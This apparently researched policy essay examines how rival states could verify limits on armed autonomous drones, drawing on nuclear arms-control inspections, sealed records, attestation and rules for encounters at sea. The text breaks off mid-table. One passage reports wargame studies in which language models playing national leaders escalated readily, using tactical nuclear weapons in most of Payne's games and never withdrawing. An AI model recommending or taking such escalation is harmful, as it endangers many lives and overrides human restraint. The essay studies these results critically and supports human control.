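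To prove that the rule always holds, engineers first show that it holds at take-off, when the circuit is disconnected. They then show that no single event, such as a clock tick or the arrival of a message, can take the controller from a state that obeys the rule to one that breaks it. It follows that no sequence of events can break the rule, however long or strange, whereas 3,000 trials cover only 3,000 sequences.

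A rival can check the proof with its own software, so it doesn't have to trust the owner's mathematicians. The owner would have to hand over the controller's code, but not its keys or its targeting software. Formal methods have also withstood attack. Engineers had proved key parts of an uncrewed helicopter's software correct before DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had hackers try to take control of the aircraft in 2015. The hackers had six weeks and started with access to one part of its computer system, but they could not reach the flight controls.

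Proofs also have gaps. The specification above does not cover the drone's location, so a drone that had strayed over the boundary could fire without breaking the rule. The proof also holds only if the clock runs properly, the switch does not stick and no other wire leads to the weapon. Engineers have to check these conditions by testing drones and taking them apart. Nobody can yet write a usable mathematical definition of "crewed boat", so this method cannot verify the choice of targets. It would be sensible to prove the controller's logic and test the radio and the switch in repeated trials.

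### Joint AI tests between governments

Governments have begun to test AI systems together, but so far only with friendly governments. The UK AI Security Institute describes three exercises by an international network of government AI testers, the first in November 2024. The third, on AI agents, involved the European Commission and representatives of eight countries, including Britain, Japan and Kenya. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Neither China nor Russia appears among the participants, and the exercise did not involve weapons. Such exercises give governments practice in agreeing on scenarios and scoring, but these participants had little reason to suspect one another of cheating.

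The commercial rivals OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025 and published the results. In 2026 they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*).

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI risks, with a round of talks due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Neither government has publicly proposed a joint test of military systems. If they ever want one, they could begin by testing the instruments, as the nuclear scientists did in 1988. Their engineers could send a few hundred recall orders to a commercial drone that neither armed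 force uses and check whether the two sides' instruments give the same readings.

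## Inspecting fielded weapons and their records

Software determines whether an armed drone waits for a pilot's order to fire or chooses targets by itself, and a technician can change that software in minutes. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a proposal for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, wrote that the conversion could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". An owner could remove a boundary or a time limit in the same way. An inspector who finds that a drone keeps to its limits therefore has little reason to expect that it still will the next day.

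Letting rivals inspect a weapon's code would not assure them that it remains controllable. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that armed forces would find such an inspection much too intrusive, and that they could upload a different version soon afterwards. Miotto (2025) adds in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that it is still uncertain how well anyone can test whether military AI behaves as its designers intended. A state that opened its code might therefore reveal secrets without convincing its rivals.

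Inspectors can rely on a finding for about as long as the owner would need to undo it. Changing software takes minutes, but rewiring a fleet takes days or weeks, so inspectors learn more from hardware. In a fleet of 40 patrol drones, the most useful part to check is the separate circuit that controls each drone's weapon. Inspectors could trace the wiring of a few randomly chosen drones to confirm that the main computer can fire the weapon only through that circuit, and that the circuit's limits are built into its components instead of loaded from a file. They could then put numbered seals on the circuits of all the drones. To widen the limits, the owner would have to break the seals and replace every circuit. However, the owner's engineers could not correct a badly chosen limit without calling the inspectors back.

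### What Cold War inspectors counted

Cold War inspectors looked for large objects that took months to build. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared where it kept its missiles, and the other side's inspectors went there to count them. American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites in 60 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states over 13 years. By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

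One of the hardest sites to monitor was a factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Up to 30 American inspectors watched the gates around the clock, though they could not enter the plant. They could weigh, measure and scan any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could pick a canister and look inside. If the factory had shipped 80 canisters in a year and hidden SS-20s in eight of them, inspectors would have had about a 59 per cent chance of finding at least one from those eight checks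 alone.

An inspector can't tell an autonomous drone from a human-controlled one by measuring it unless its owner builds in a difference. The SALT II treaty of 1979 required bombers that could carry nuclear-armed cruise missiles to look different from those that could not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The plug that puts a drone in its peacetime setting could likewise be bright orange and stick out of the fuselage. Inspectors could then see which drones had one, although they would need to test a few to make sure the plugs were not dummies.

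The START treaty of 1991 covered long-range nuclear weapons and allowed 12 types of inspection. Each year, a side could make up to 15 visits to check declared numbers or suspect sites, up to ten to count warheads, and up to three to facilities that the other side had declared closed. The two sides also listed the serial numbers of their mobile missiles, so inspectors could identify any missile that had not been declared. New START, which replaced the treaty in 2011, allowed 18 inspections a year. Both sides used all 18 in the first year, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

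Up to ten of those inspections could include a warhead count. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how the host declared the number of warheads on each missile at the base, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted. If a fifth of the declarations had been false, one count would have had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a false one, and ten counts a chance of almost 90 per cent. This worked because the host could hardly remove extra warheads after the inspectors had chosen a missile, but a drone unit could reload the permitted software while the inspectors were driving from the airport.

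The Vienna Document, which European and North American states first adopted in 1990, covers conventional forces. The 2011 version requires each state to accept up to three inspections a year of areas that other states choose, invite observers to exercises of 13,000 troops or more, and demonstrate new types of major weapons to the other members. Miotto suggests similar demonstrations of weapons that use AI, since the host could show what a vehicle does without sharing its software. But the host would also choose what the visitors saw. Miotto is less hopeful about inviting observers to exercises, because states would probably find that too intrusive.

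Inspectors can also miss weapons if they look only where the host sends them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but an earlier system that concentrated on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Inspectors who visited only declared drone bases could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

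### The decline of inspection

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). Russia refused to let them resume in 2022 and announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits on their nuclear arsenals for the first time in decades (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026).

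Russia had offered to respect the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but apparently did not reply before the treaty expired (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Six months later there was still no dialogue, according to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November 2026 Trump said he was open to inspections in the United States, Russia and China as part of a deal to cut nuclear arsenals (Vedomosti, *Трамп не исключил инспекций ядерных арсеналов в США, России и Китае*, 2026).

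Verification has also become rarer in new agreements. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analyses 128 arms control agreements from an Uppsala University database, dating from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, not even a consultation procedure. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The analysis came out of a two-day research event and gives every agreement equal weight, so the percentages are a rough guide.

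Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on dumdum bullets and blinding lasers, even though those bans have no compliance measures. But an army gives up little by obeying them. A drone that doesn't wait for permission to fire might win a battle, so a rival has more reason to suspect cheating.

### Sealed records of human control

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking after an attack whether a person had ordered it, because inspectors cannot establish this in advance. Their method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A state can therefore hand over the hash of a secret recording at once and the recording much later, and anyone can then check that the two match.

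With the details that Altmann added in 2024, the method works like this:

1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also stores codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a device on the console calculates a hash of the recording and adds the time. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because its design is public. The state keeps the recording.
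3. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the drone. Its presence there is evidence that the two were in contact at the time of the attack.
4. The drone's glass box notes when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the drone's own data. The firing time must be later than the operator's order.
5. An international organisation collects the hashes, either during inspections or over a secure connection.
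6. Months later, the organisation asks for the recordings of some attacks, which it chooses at random or because someone has raised doubts. It recalculates the hashes and compares them with the ones it holds.

Suppose a state recorded 2,000 attacks in a war, and in 5 per cent of them no person gave the order. If the recordings were genuine, inspectors who opened 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such attack. Altmann expects the recording equipment to cost very little compared with the drones, since armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks.

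Gubrud and Altmann designed the method to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, but a state that keeps such weapons could use it too. Its patrol drones could log their positions, arming signals and recall orders on each flight, and the state could deposit a hash of each log. If the rival suspected that a drone had crossed the boundary or fired without an arming signal, it could ask for that flight's log. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes even before there is a treaty.

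**False records.** A matching hash shows that nobody has changed a recording since the hash was calculated, but the recording may have been false from the start. The owner could let the drone's computer choose a target, issue an order in an operator's name and add AI-generated video of hands on a console. The forgery would have to be ready by the time the hash was due, which is difficult if the console deposits each hash abroad within a minute. But if inspectors collect the hashes every three months, an owner that has learned to reset the glass box's clock has three months to prepare its forgeries. Frequent deposits therefore protect against forgery better than elaborate recordings do.

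Even a genuine recording can mislead. If an operator approves 300 targets in an hour, the recordings will show a person ordering every attack, even though the operator had an average of only 12 seconds for each. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. That standard is much higher than requiring someone to press a button, and it is harder to check from a video.

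**Unrecorded weapons.** A state could keep a second fleet without glass boxes. Its enemy has some chance of noticing, because the enemy knows when drones have hit it. If a drone destroys a radar at 14:32 and no deposited hash matches that time, the state may have used an unrecorded drone, or a third party may have carried out the attack.

A bigger gap is that many attack drones destroy themselves and any glass box on board. For these, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the console before the attack and that the console calculate both hashes. But a jammed drone can't send its data, and two hashes from the same console are not independent evidence. The method therefore suits reusable patrol drones better than the one-way drones now common in Ukraine.

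**Wartime secrecy.** Anyone who stole the hashes could not recover the recordings' contents and would get only "strings of gibberish", as Gubrud and Altmann write. But the number of hashes and their times would reveal how often a force attacks and when. A state could hide this by combining each day's hashes into one and depositing only that. If it had made 1,000 recordings that day, it could later prove that a particular one was among them by revealing ten other hashes. However, the enemy could no longer check whether each attack has a hash with a matching time.

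The recordings themselves are more sensitive. Altmann expects states to release them after some months, probably not much more than a year. The full-scale war in Ukraine has lasted more than four years, so an enemy could still learn from a year-old video how well a drone's camera works and how its operators choose targets. A state could calculate separate hashes for the command log and the video, and release only the log. It could also refuse to release anything, and honest states may sometimes have good reason to. Altmann acknowledges that nobody knows whether states would hand over their recordings, and that possible ways of cheating still need systematic study.

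### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors can also learn too much. A radiation detector that can confirm a warhead is present can also pick up clues to its design, as the 1989 experiment on a Soviet cruiser showed. An information barrier is equipment or a procedure that gives inspectors a yes-or-no answer without revealing the secret data behind it. New START used a simple version, allowing the host to cover the warheads before inspectors counted them.

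From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a more advanced version. A detector would measure the radiation from a closed container, and a shielded computer would compare the result with agreed thresholds. It would check, for example, whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether it exceeded a certain amount. Inspectors would see only a green or red light. The three parties never put the system into regular use.

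The host has reason to worry that such a device secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector has reason to worry that it shows green whatever is in the container. As with the meters in a joint test, the inspector can choose which of several identical copies to use and dismantle others, but the host keeps any copy that has measured a real warhead.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method in which the device never measures anything secret that it could leak. In a simplified example, a genuine warhead adds 600 counts to a detector, a number only the host knows. The host secretly loads two detectors with 400 counts each. The inspector chooses which one to use on a warhead known to be genuine and which to use on the object being checked. If both detectors end up at the agreed total of 1,000, the objects match, and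 the inspector has not learned that a warhead adds 600.

A fake that adds only 450 counts would bring its detector to 850. The host could load one detector with 550 to compensate, but half the time the inspector would use that detector on the genuine warhead and get 1,150. A cheating host would get through ten rounds undetected only about once in 1,000 attempts. In a 2016 laboratory experiment, a version of this method distinguished between different arrangements of metal cubes, but no treaty has used it on warheads. The method also requires the inspector to have one warhead known to be genuine, such as one taken from a randomly chosen missile in the field.

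An information barrier for drones could be simpler, because two copies of a file are either identical or not. A jointly built reader could compare the limits stored in a drone's firing circuit with the published ones and show a green light if they matched. The rival would not see the rest of the software. But the owner could load the correct limits just before the inspection and remove them afterwards, so the rival would also want a way to check between visits.

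### Attestation

Attestation, a device's signed statement of which software it is running, would let a rival check a drone at any time without visiting the base. The process has five steps:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a secret key that is never supposed to leave it. The manufacturer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the drone starts up, the chip calculates a hash of the software before the software runs.
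3. The rival sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number together and returns them.
5. The rival checks the signature with the public key, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hash with that of the software that passed the joint tests.

The random number prevents the owner from recording a correct answer and replaying it later. The rival learns whether the software has changed but not what it contains. The hash has to cover everything that affects the drone's behaviour, including its target library and mission settings. Otherwise the owner could alter those and still pass the check.

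The main weakness is that the suspected cheat is a government that has the chip and can work on it in a laboratory for years. If its engineers extract the secret key, they can sign any statement they like. Companies, by contrast, often use attestation to check remotely that a hacker has not changed a computer's software. In 2025 several academic teams defeated the attestation of widely used server chips to which they had physical access, in some cases with equipment costing less than $1,000. Chipmakers generally replied that they had not designed these products to withstand physical attacks. Specialised chips can resist such attacks better, but a rival would be rash to assume that a state's best laboratory could not break them.

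The owner could also cheat without breaking the chip, by leaving it in the drone to respond to the rival's queries while a second computer flew the aircraft and controlled the weapon. To prevent this, engineers could make the chip part of the firing circuit, so that no current reached the weapon without it. The owner would then have to rewire the drone to get around the chip, and inspectors could look for signs of rewiring.

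Inspectors could also remove some of the chips each year and examine them. If the owner had tampered with ten of the 40, a random sample of five would include at least one of them about 78 per cent of the time. However, some attacks leave no marks on the chip, so the inspectors might not recognise a tampered one.

The two states would also have to agree on who makes the chips, since neither would trust the other's factory. They could order a batch from a third country and each dismantle a random sample, though both might miss a well-hidden flaw. Baker thought similar checks on the chips that train AI models could become workable with more research, but expected that inspectors would still have to confirm that the mechanisms were present and intact.

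### Evidence that needs no consent

A rival can also collect evidence without the owner's permission, using satellites, radar, intercepted communications, spies and, in wartime, wreckage. After New START inspections ended, such sources still gave the State Department high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. But the department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year, and it could not be sure without inspections or data. Satellites would likewise be much better at detecting a new base with 400 drones than a changed setting in 40 existing ones.

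Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, lists signs that a drone has attacked autonomously. It may react faster than a person could, or belong to a swarm too large for human operators to coordinate. Each sign has other possible explanations. For example, Kallenborn notes that drones following preprogrammed routes can look like a swarm. An owner could also add a two-second delay to make its drones seem human-operated.

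Wreckage provides better evidence, but it can mislead too. Kallenborn argues that a drone with no means of receiving remote commands very probably operated autonomously, but it may have needed no receiver because a person chose the coordinates of a fixed target before launch. Kallenborn also argues that a drone without a specialised AI chip very probably lacked autonomous capabilities, but Israel's Harpy, whose design predates modern AI chips, can find and attack radars by itself. Military drones may also destroy themselves or encrypt their data. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya, but the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way.

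States can make it easier for rivals to monitor their weapons. START and New START both banned interfering with satellites and other outside monitoring, or impeding it through concealment. START also banned encrypting the data that missiles transmitted during almost all test flights, so that each side could record the other's. New START required the two sides to exchange data from up to five launches a year. States with autonomous drones could similarly agree to leave the firing circuit's status signal unencrypted during announced test flights, but still encrypt video and targeting data.

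A rival would be wise to combine methods that fail in different ways. For the 40 patrol drones, it could inspect the firing circuits of a random sample each year, request attestations between visits, and compare its own radar tracks with the sealed flight logs. To hide a stray flight, the owner would then have to forge its log before depositing the hash, without knowing what the rival's radar had recorded. The rival would still have little evidence about how the drones choose targets.

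| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting drones at bases | How many declared drones there are, and where | Locations and strength of units | The owner hides drones elsewhere or changes their software later |
| Examining and sealing firing circuits | That the main computer cannot bypass the built-in limits | Wiring and part of the drone's construction | The owner rewires drones and forges the seals |
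| Sealed records | Whether a person ordered an attack, or whether a flight kept to its limits | The timing of attacks, and later the contents of any opened recording | The owner forges the recording at the start, uses unrecorded drones or refuses to open the file |
| Information barrier | That stored limits match the agreed ones during an inspection | Very little, if the device works as intended | One side tampers with the device, or the owner changes the limits afterwards |
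| Attestation | That a chip is running the tested software | When the software changes, and which chip is answering | The owner extracts the key or connects the weapon to another computer |
| Intelligence collection | Large deployments, movements and some signs of autonomous attack | Nothing that the owner has agreed to reveal, but sharing the evidence may expose the rival's sources | Small or software-only changes go unnoticed, and the signs have innocent explanations |

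## Rules for encounters between forces

A drone that operates within all the limits its owner has promised can still start a fight if a nearby warship mistakes its approach for an attack. Rules for encounters reduce that danger by telling both forces how to behave when they meet, and a rival can check with its own radar whether a drone followed them. The value of these rules depends partly on how likely autonomous weapons are to turn an encounter into a war, and the evidence on that is limited.

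### Do machines escalate?

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear that fast machines could start a "flash war", but that fear has only indirect support in history. CNAS notes that few major wars have grown out of close encounters between ships or aircraft. Its nearest example is the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964, where people made all the mistakes and had time to correct them. American sailors in bad weather mistook false radar returns for a North Vietnamese torpedo attack. The commander on the scene reported his doubts within hours, but President Johnson ordered air strikes anyway.

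RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which both sides had AI and autonomous forces. The speed of those forces led to escalation that nobody intended. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. If real commanders did the same, they would hand more decisions to machines in a crisis, when their rivals would most want people in charge.

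But RAND's conclusions come from one exploratory game. By the 5 per cent standard that testers use, a single game that escalates is consistent with a true escalation rate anywhere from one game in 20 to every game. Without a comparison group, a single game also can't separate the effect of autonomy from the effects of the scenario and the players.

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg gave groups of national security professionals a crisis in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft, and varied whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew. Groups that lost a drone responded with more restraint. President Trump reasoned similarly after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, saying that a person on board "would have made a big difference".

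Shugart (2024) argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that this restraint may lead states to harass and destroy each other's drones more often because doing so seems safe, although each loss is less likely to lead to war. The restraint also applies only when a drone is attacked. If a drone kills sailors, their government has as much reason for anger as if a crewed ship had fired.

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders in simulated crises. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models and experts made broadly similar choices but favoured some different actions. In 2025, researchers from CSIS and Scale AI tested seven models on 400 crisis scenarios and found that some recommended escalation much more readily than others.

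The most alarming results came from Kenneth Payne of King's College London in early 2026. He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of nuclear-armed rivals. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw.

Those figures may reflect the rules of the game more than the models. A response in War on the Rocks describes games in which the models had no set goals and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. It suggests that escalation depends on the objectives the game sets, not on the model's disposition. However, it reports only three cases, each run a few times, and acknowledges that the results don't show which of the changes mattered. The 2025 comparison is partial evidence against this explanation, since different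 models reacted differently to the same scenarios.

These games can reveal ways for a crisis to escalate, but none can give the probability that a patrol drone will start a war. The players know that nobody will die, and the designer decides which crises arise and often which moves are possible. The language models were making decisions for a head of government, whereas a drone over a strait decides whether to turn, keep going or fire. Newer models have also replaced the ones Payne tested. RAND's players did find one path to escalation that rules could address, in which forces respond to each other faster than their commanders can talk.

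### How the 1972 agreement worked

American and Soviet warships harassed each other for much of the 1960s. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to prevent incidents on and over the high seas.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to follow the international collision regulations and stay well clear of each other's formations. Ships could still spy on each other, but only from a distance that avoided any risk of collision. Crews could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots could not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.

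The agreement also made behaviour easier to interpret. Ships had to use recognised signals to show what they were doing, such as preparing to launch aircraft. Each side had to broadcast a warning, normally three to five days ahead, of any activity that would endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents, so an admiral could complain about a reckless captain without starting a diplomatic dispute.

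According to CNAS, the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. It is unclear exactly how much of the improvement it caused, because relations between the two governments were also improving when they signed it. In February 1988, Soviet warships in the Black Sea deliberately bumped two American ships that were asserting a right of passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The agreement's rules for avoiding accidents could not settle this dispute over passage.

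In negotiations for the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans preferred to leave it to the captains' judgement. Relying on judgement worked because experienced sailors on both sides had a similar idea of what "well clear" meant. A drone's programmer has to specify the distance as a number, so an agreement for autonomous craft would have to set one.

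### The agreements of 1989 and 2014

In June 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a second agreement, on preventing dangerous military activities. It covered land forces as well as ships and aircraft, and dealt with four dangers: straying into the other side's territory, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, disrupting operations in an agreed "special caution area", and interfering with command networks in a way that could cause harm. It also gave commanders radio frequencies and simple phrases to use when contacting each other.

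Much of the 1989 agreement would apply to drones today. A laser can blind a drone's camera, and jamming can cut the drone off from its operators. But the agreement was tested only briefly, because it took effect in January 1990 and the Soviet Union broke up less than two years later.

The United States and China adopted rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015. Both countries' navies also follow the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of signals and manoeuvres that Pacific navies agreed in 2014. These rules have not stopped dangerous encounters. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea.

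One explanation is that the two governments want different things from such encounters. Shugart argues that Chinese officials deliberately make American operations near China seem risky to discourage them, and treat military contacts as a reward for good behaviour. If he is right, a rule that makes encounters safer removes some of China's leverage. But China may see drones differently, because deliberately creating a danger helps China only while it can control that danger. CNAS notes that Chinese military doctrine emphasises keeping "effective control" of a crisis. In 2020 a Chinese senior colonel, Zhou Bo, proposed confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as a model.

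### Fitting the rules to drones

The existing agreements were mostly written for crewed ships and aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart says the fighter's behaviour would have violated the 1972 agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. He finds similar gaps in the 2014 US-China rules, whose definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Those rules tell commanders not to shine lasers at people, but do not mention blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link.

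In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement." It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave when they meet other forces and include notice of deployments in disputed areas.

Horowitz and Scharre look for rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. For example, soldiers who pretend to surrender and then open fire teach the enemy to ignore real surrenders. The two also describe how a good rule failed when the old law of prize, which required a warship to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, was applied to submarines. In the First World War, submarines could do that only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, so their commanders stopped obeying the law. A rule that drones must always answer a radio call would fail in the same way once both sides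 in a war started jamming.

In 2024, Shugart proposed a more detailed package of measures for the United States and China, published by CNAS. Several of them would change what a ship's captain knows about an approaching drone.

**Sea and air rules.** The simplest step is to extend the existing agreements to uncrewed craft. The United States could start by declaring that it will apply them to all encounters with drones, although Shugart warns that China might be suspicious of an American first move. The international collision rules also need revising, since they were written for ships with a master on the bridge who can see lights and hear signals. Two navies could agree on their own version much sooner than the International Maritime Organization, which in early 2024 planned to have binding rules for autonomous merchant ships by 2028 but later moved its target to 2032.

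**Signals.** States would publish radio frequencies on which other craft could reach their drones or the drones' operators. The drones could also broadcast their identity and position, and a warship could check the position against its own radar. But broadcasting its position would make a drone much less useful for secret surveillance.

Horowitz and Scharre also consider lights or radio signals that show how autonomous a drone is. An observer couldn't tell whether a light that means "autonomous" was accurate, and the light would be hard to interpret because many drones switch between modes. They warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be as dangerous as no signal. A signal showing whether the drone is armed would be more useful, and an observer can sometimes check this by looking at the drone.

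States could agree that a drone its operators can no longer direct would broadcast a set signal, or that its owner would announce the loss. This is hard for a navy to accept, because it would reveal to a rival that one of its weapons had failed and roughly where to find it. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines while its mother ship was trying to recover it, and China kept it for five days. An agreement on lost-control signals would therefore also need to ban seizing the craft that sends one.

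**Exclusion zones.** States could keep armed drones out of the most dangerous areas. Both sides usually claim these areas, so a government that withdraws its drones may seem to weaken its claim. CNAS therefore suggests that states agree in advance on the types of area to be covered, then announce particular ones when tension rises. Both sides could still use unarmed drones to monitor these areas.

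Such limits may reduce deaths even when they don't prevent fighting. India and China had agreed to restrict their forces along their border, but in June 2020 their soldiers fought a deadly battle there. They used fists and clubs instead of guns, which CNAS thinks may have kept the number of deaths down.

**No nuclear weapons.** CNAS would ban nuclear weapons from all uncrewed ships, aircraft and submarines. The United States and China would give up little under the ban, but CNAS says a rival can't readily verify whether a drone is carrying a nuclear weapon. The United States also has a long-standing policy of not discussing which of its ships carry nuclear weapons. The 1989 experiment on a Soviet cruiser suggests that a helicopter could detect an unshielded warhead from tens of metres away, if the owner let it come that close. Russia would be harder to persuade, because it has been developing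 Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and announced a test of it in October 2025.

**Notice of exercises.** Twenty drones flying towards a border could be an exercise or an attack. If a state gives three days' notice of the area, the hours, the number of drones and whether they will be armed, its rival can compare the notice with what appears on radar. Notice is easy to give, but a state could use an announced exercise to hide preparations for an attack. The rival should therefore relax only as far as the announced activity would justify, and pay most attention to anything that differs from the notice.

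CNAS would let either side suspend every measure except the nuclear ban at any time. The package would still have some value, even if a state used this right an hour before attacking, because the suspension would warn its rival. To attack by surprise, the state would have to break the rules without notice, which would give its rival a clear violation to point to.

### A human decision before the first shot

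The most important rule is that an armed drone must not fire first unless a person has approved the shot. Horowitz and Scharre call a version of this a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous systems fire only if someone fires on them. If both sides adopt this posture and their sensors work perfectly, no drone will start a fight.

Sensors do not work perfectly. Suppose a fleet's drones meet foreign ships 2,000 times a year, and in one encounter in 10,000 the software mistakes a flare or a sudden turn for an attack. About once every five years, the fleet would "return fire" at a ship that had done nothing. The owner can avoid this by requiring human approval for return fire too, at least in peacetime. It would sometimes lose a drone that could have defended itself, but the drone has no crew to protect. Automatic guns that defend crewed ships against missiles would need an exemption, because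 sailors could die while an officer decides whether to approve a shot.

Navies would object that the side that attacks effectively first usually wins a missile battle, as CNAS acknowledges. The rule, like a promise of recall, is therefore more believable on patrol than in a war. Even on patrol, drones may hold their fire only because nothing has provoked them, so a rival would still want the sealed flight records and circuit inspections described earlier.

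In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". CNAS had suggested such a commitment in 2021 and observed that cheating would do the other side fairly little harm, because most states would sign only if they already meant to keep people in control. By the same logic, the two governments gave up little by making the statement. It is also narrow, since a president could keep the final decision but base it on a false warning from an AI system.

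In September 2026, after Biden had left office, a group of American and Chinese security experts proposed safeguards for military AI that build on the principle, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports the group's warning that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons may now be easier to reach than agreements on either alone.

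The two governments have since used broader language. In its account of Xi's White House visit in September 2026, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The dialogue and incident channel proposed around that visit have no means of enforcement or verification (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

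A rule that humans must be involved in "major" operations would leave out most incidents between forces. A drone firing one missile at a patrol boat is not a major operation, although it may lead to one. "Involved" is also vague, since it would cover the officer who sent the drone out that morning, even if nobody approved the shot. Rivals could hold a government to the rule only if it required a named command post to approve each first shot.

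### A drone meets a warship

Suppose an armed patrol drone is flying towards a foreign destroyer to identify it. The drone covers three kilometres a minute, and at 14:02 an ordinary fault cuts its link to the operators. A second armed drone is patrolling nearby.

In the version with rules, the drone's owner has published its patrol area, its radio frequency and the route it flies when it loses its link. Both sides have agreed to keep drones five kilometres from warships, not to point targeting radar at each other, and not to let any drone fire without human approval.

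| Time | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The destroyer's radar detects a drone 15 km away and closing. Nobody on board knows whose it is or whether it is armed. | The drone broadcasts its owner, its position and the fact that it is armed. The position matches the ship's radar. |
| 14:01 | At 12 km, an officer calls the drone on an emergency frequency. It has no receiver for that frequency, so its operators never hear the call. | The officer calls on the published frequency. An operator answers and turns the drone onto a course that will pass six kilometres from the ship. |
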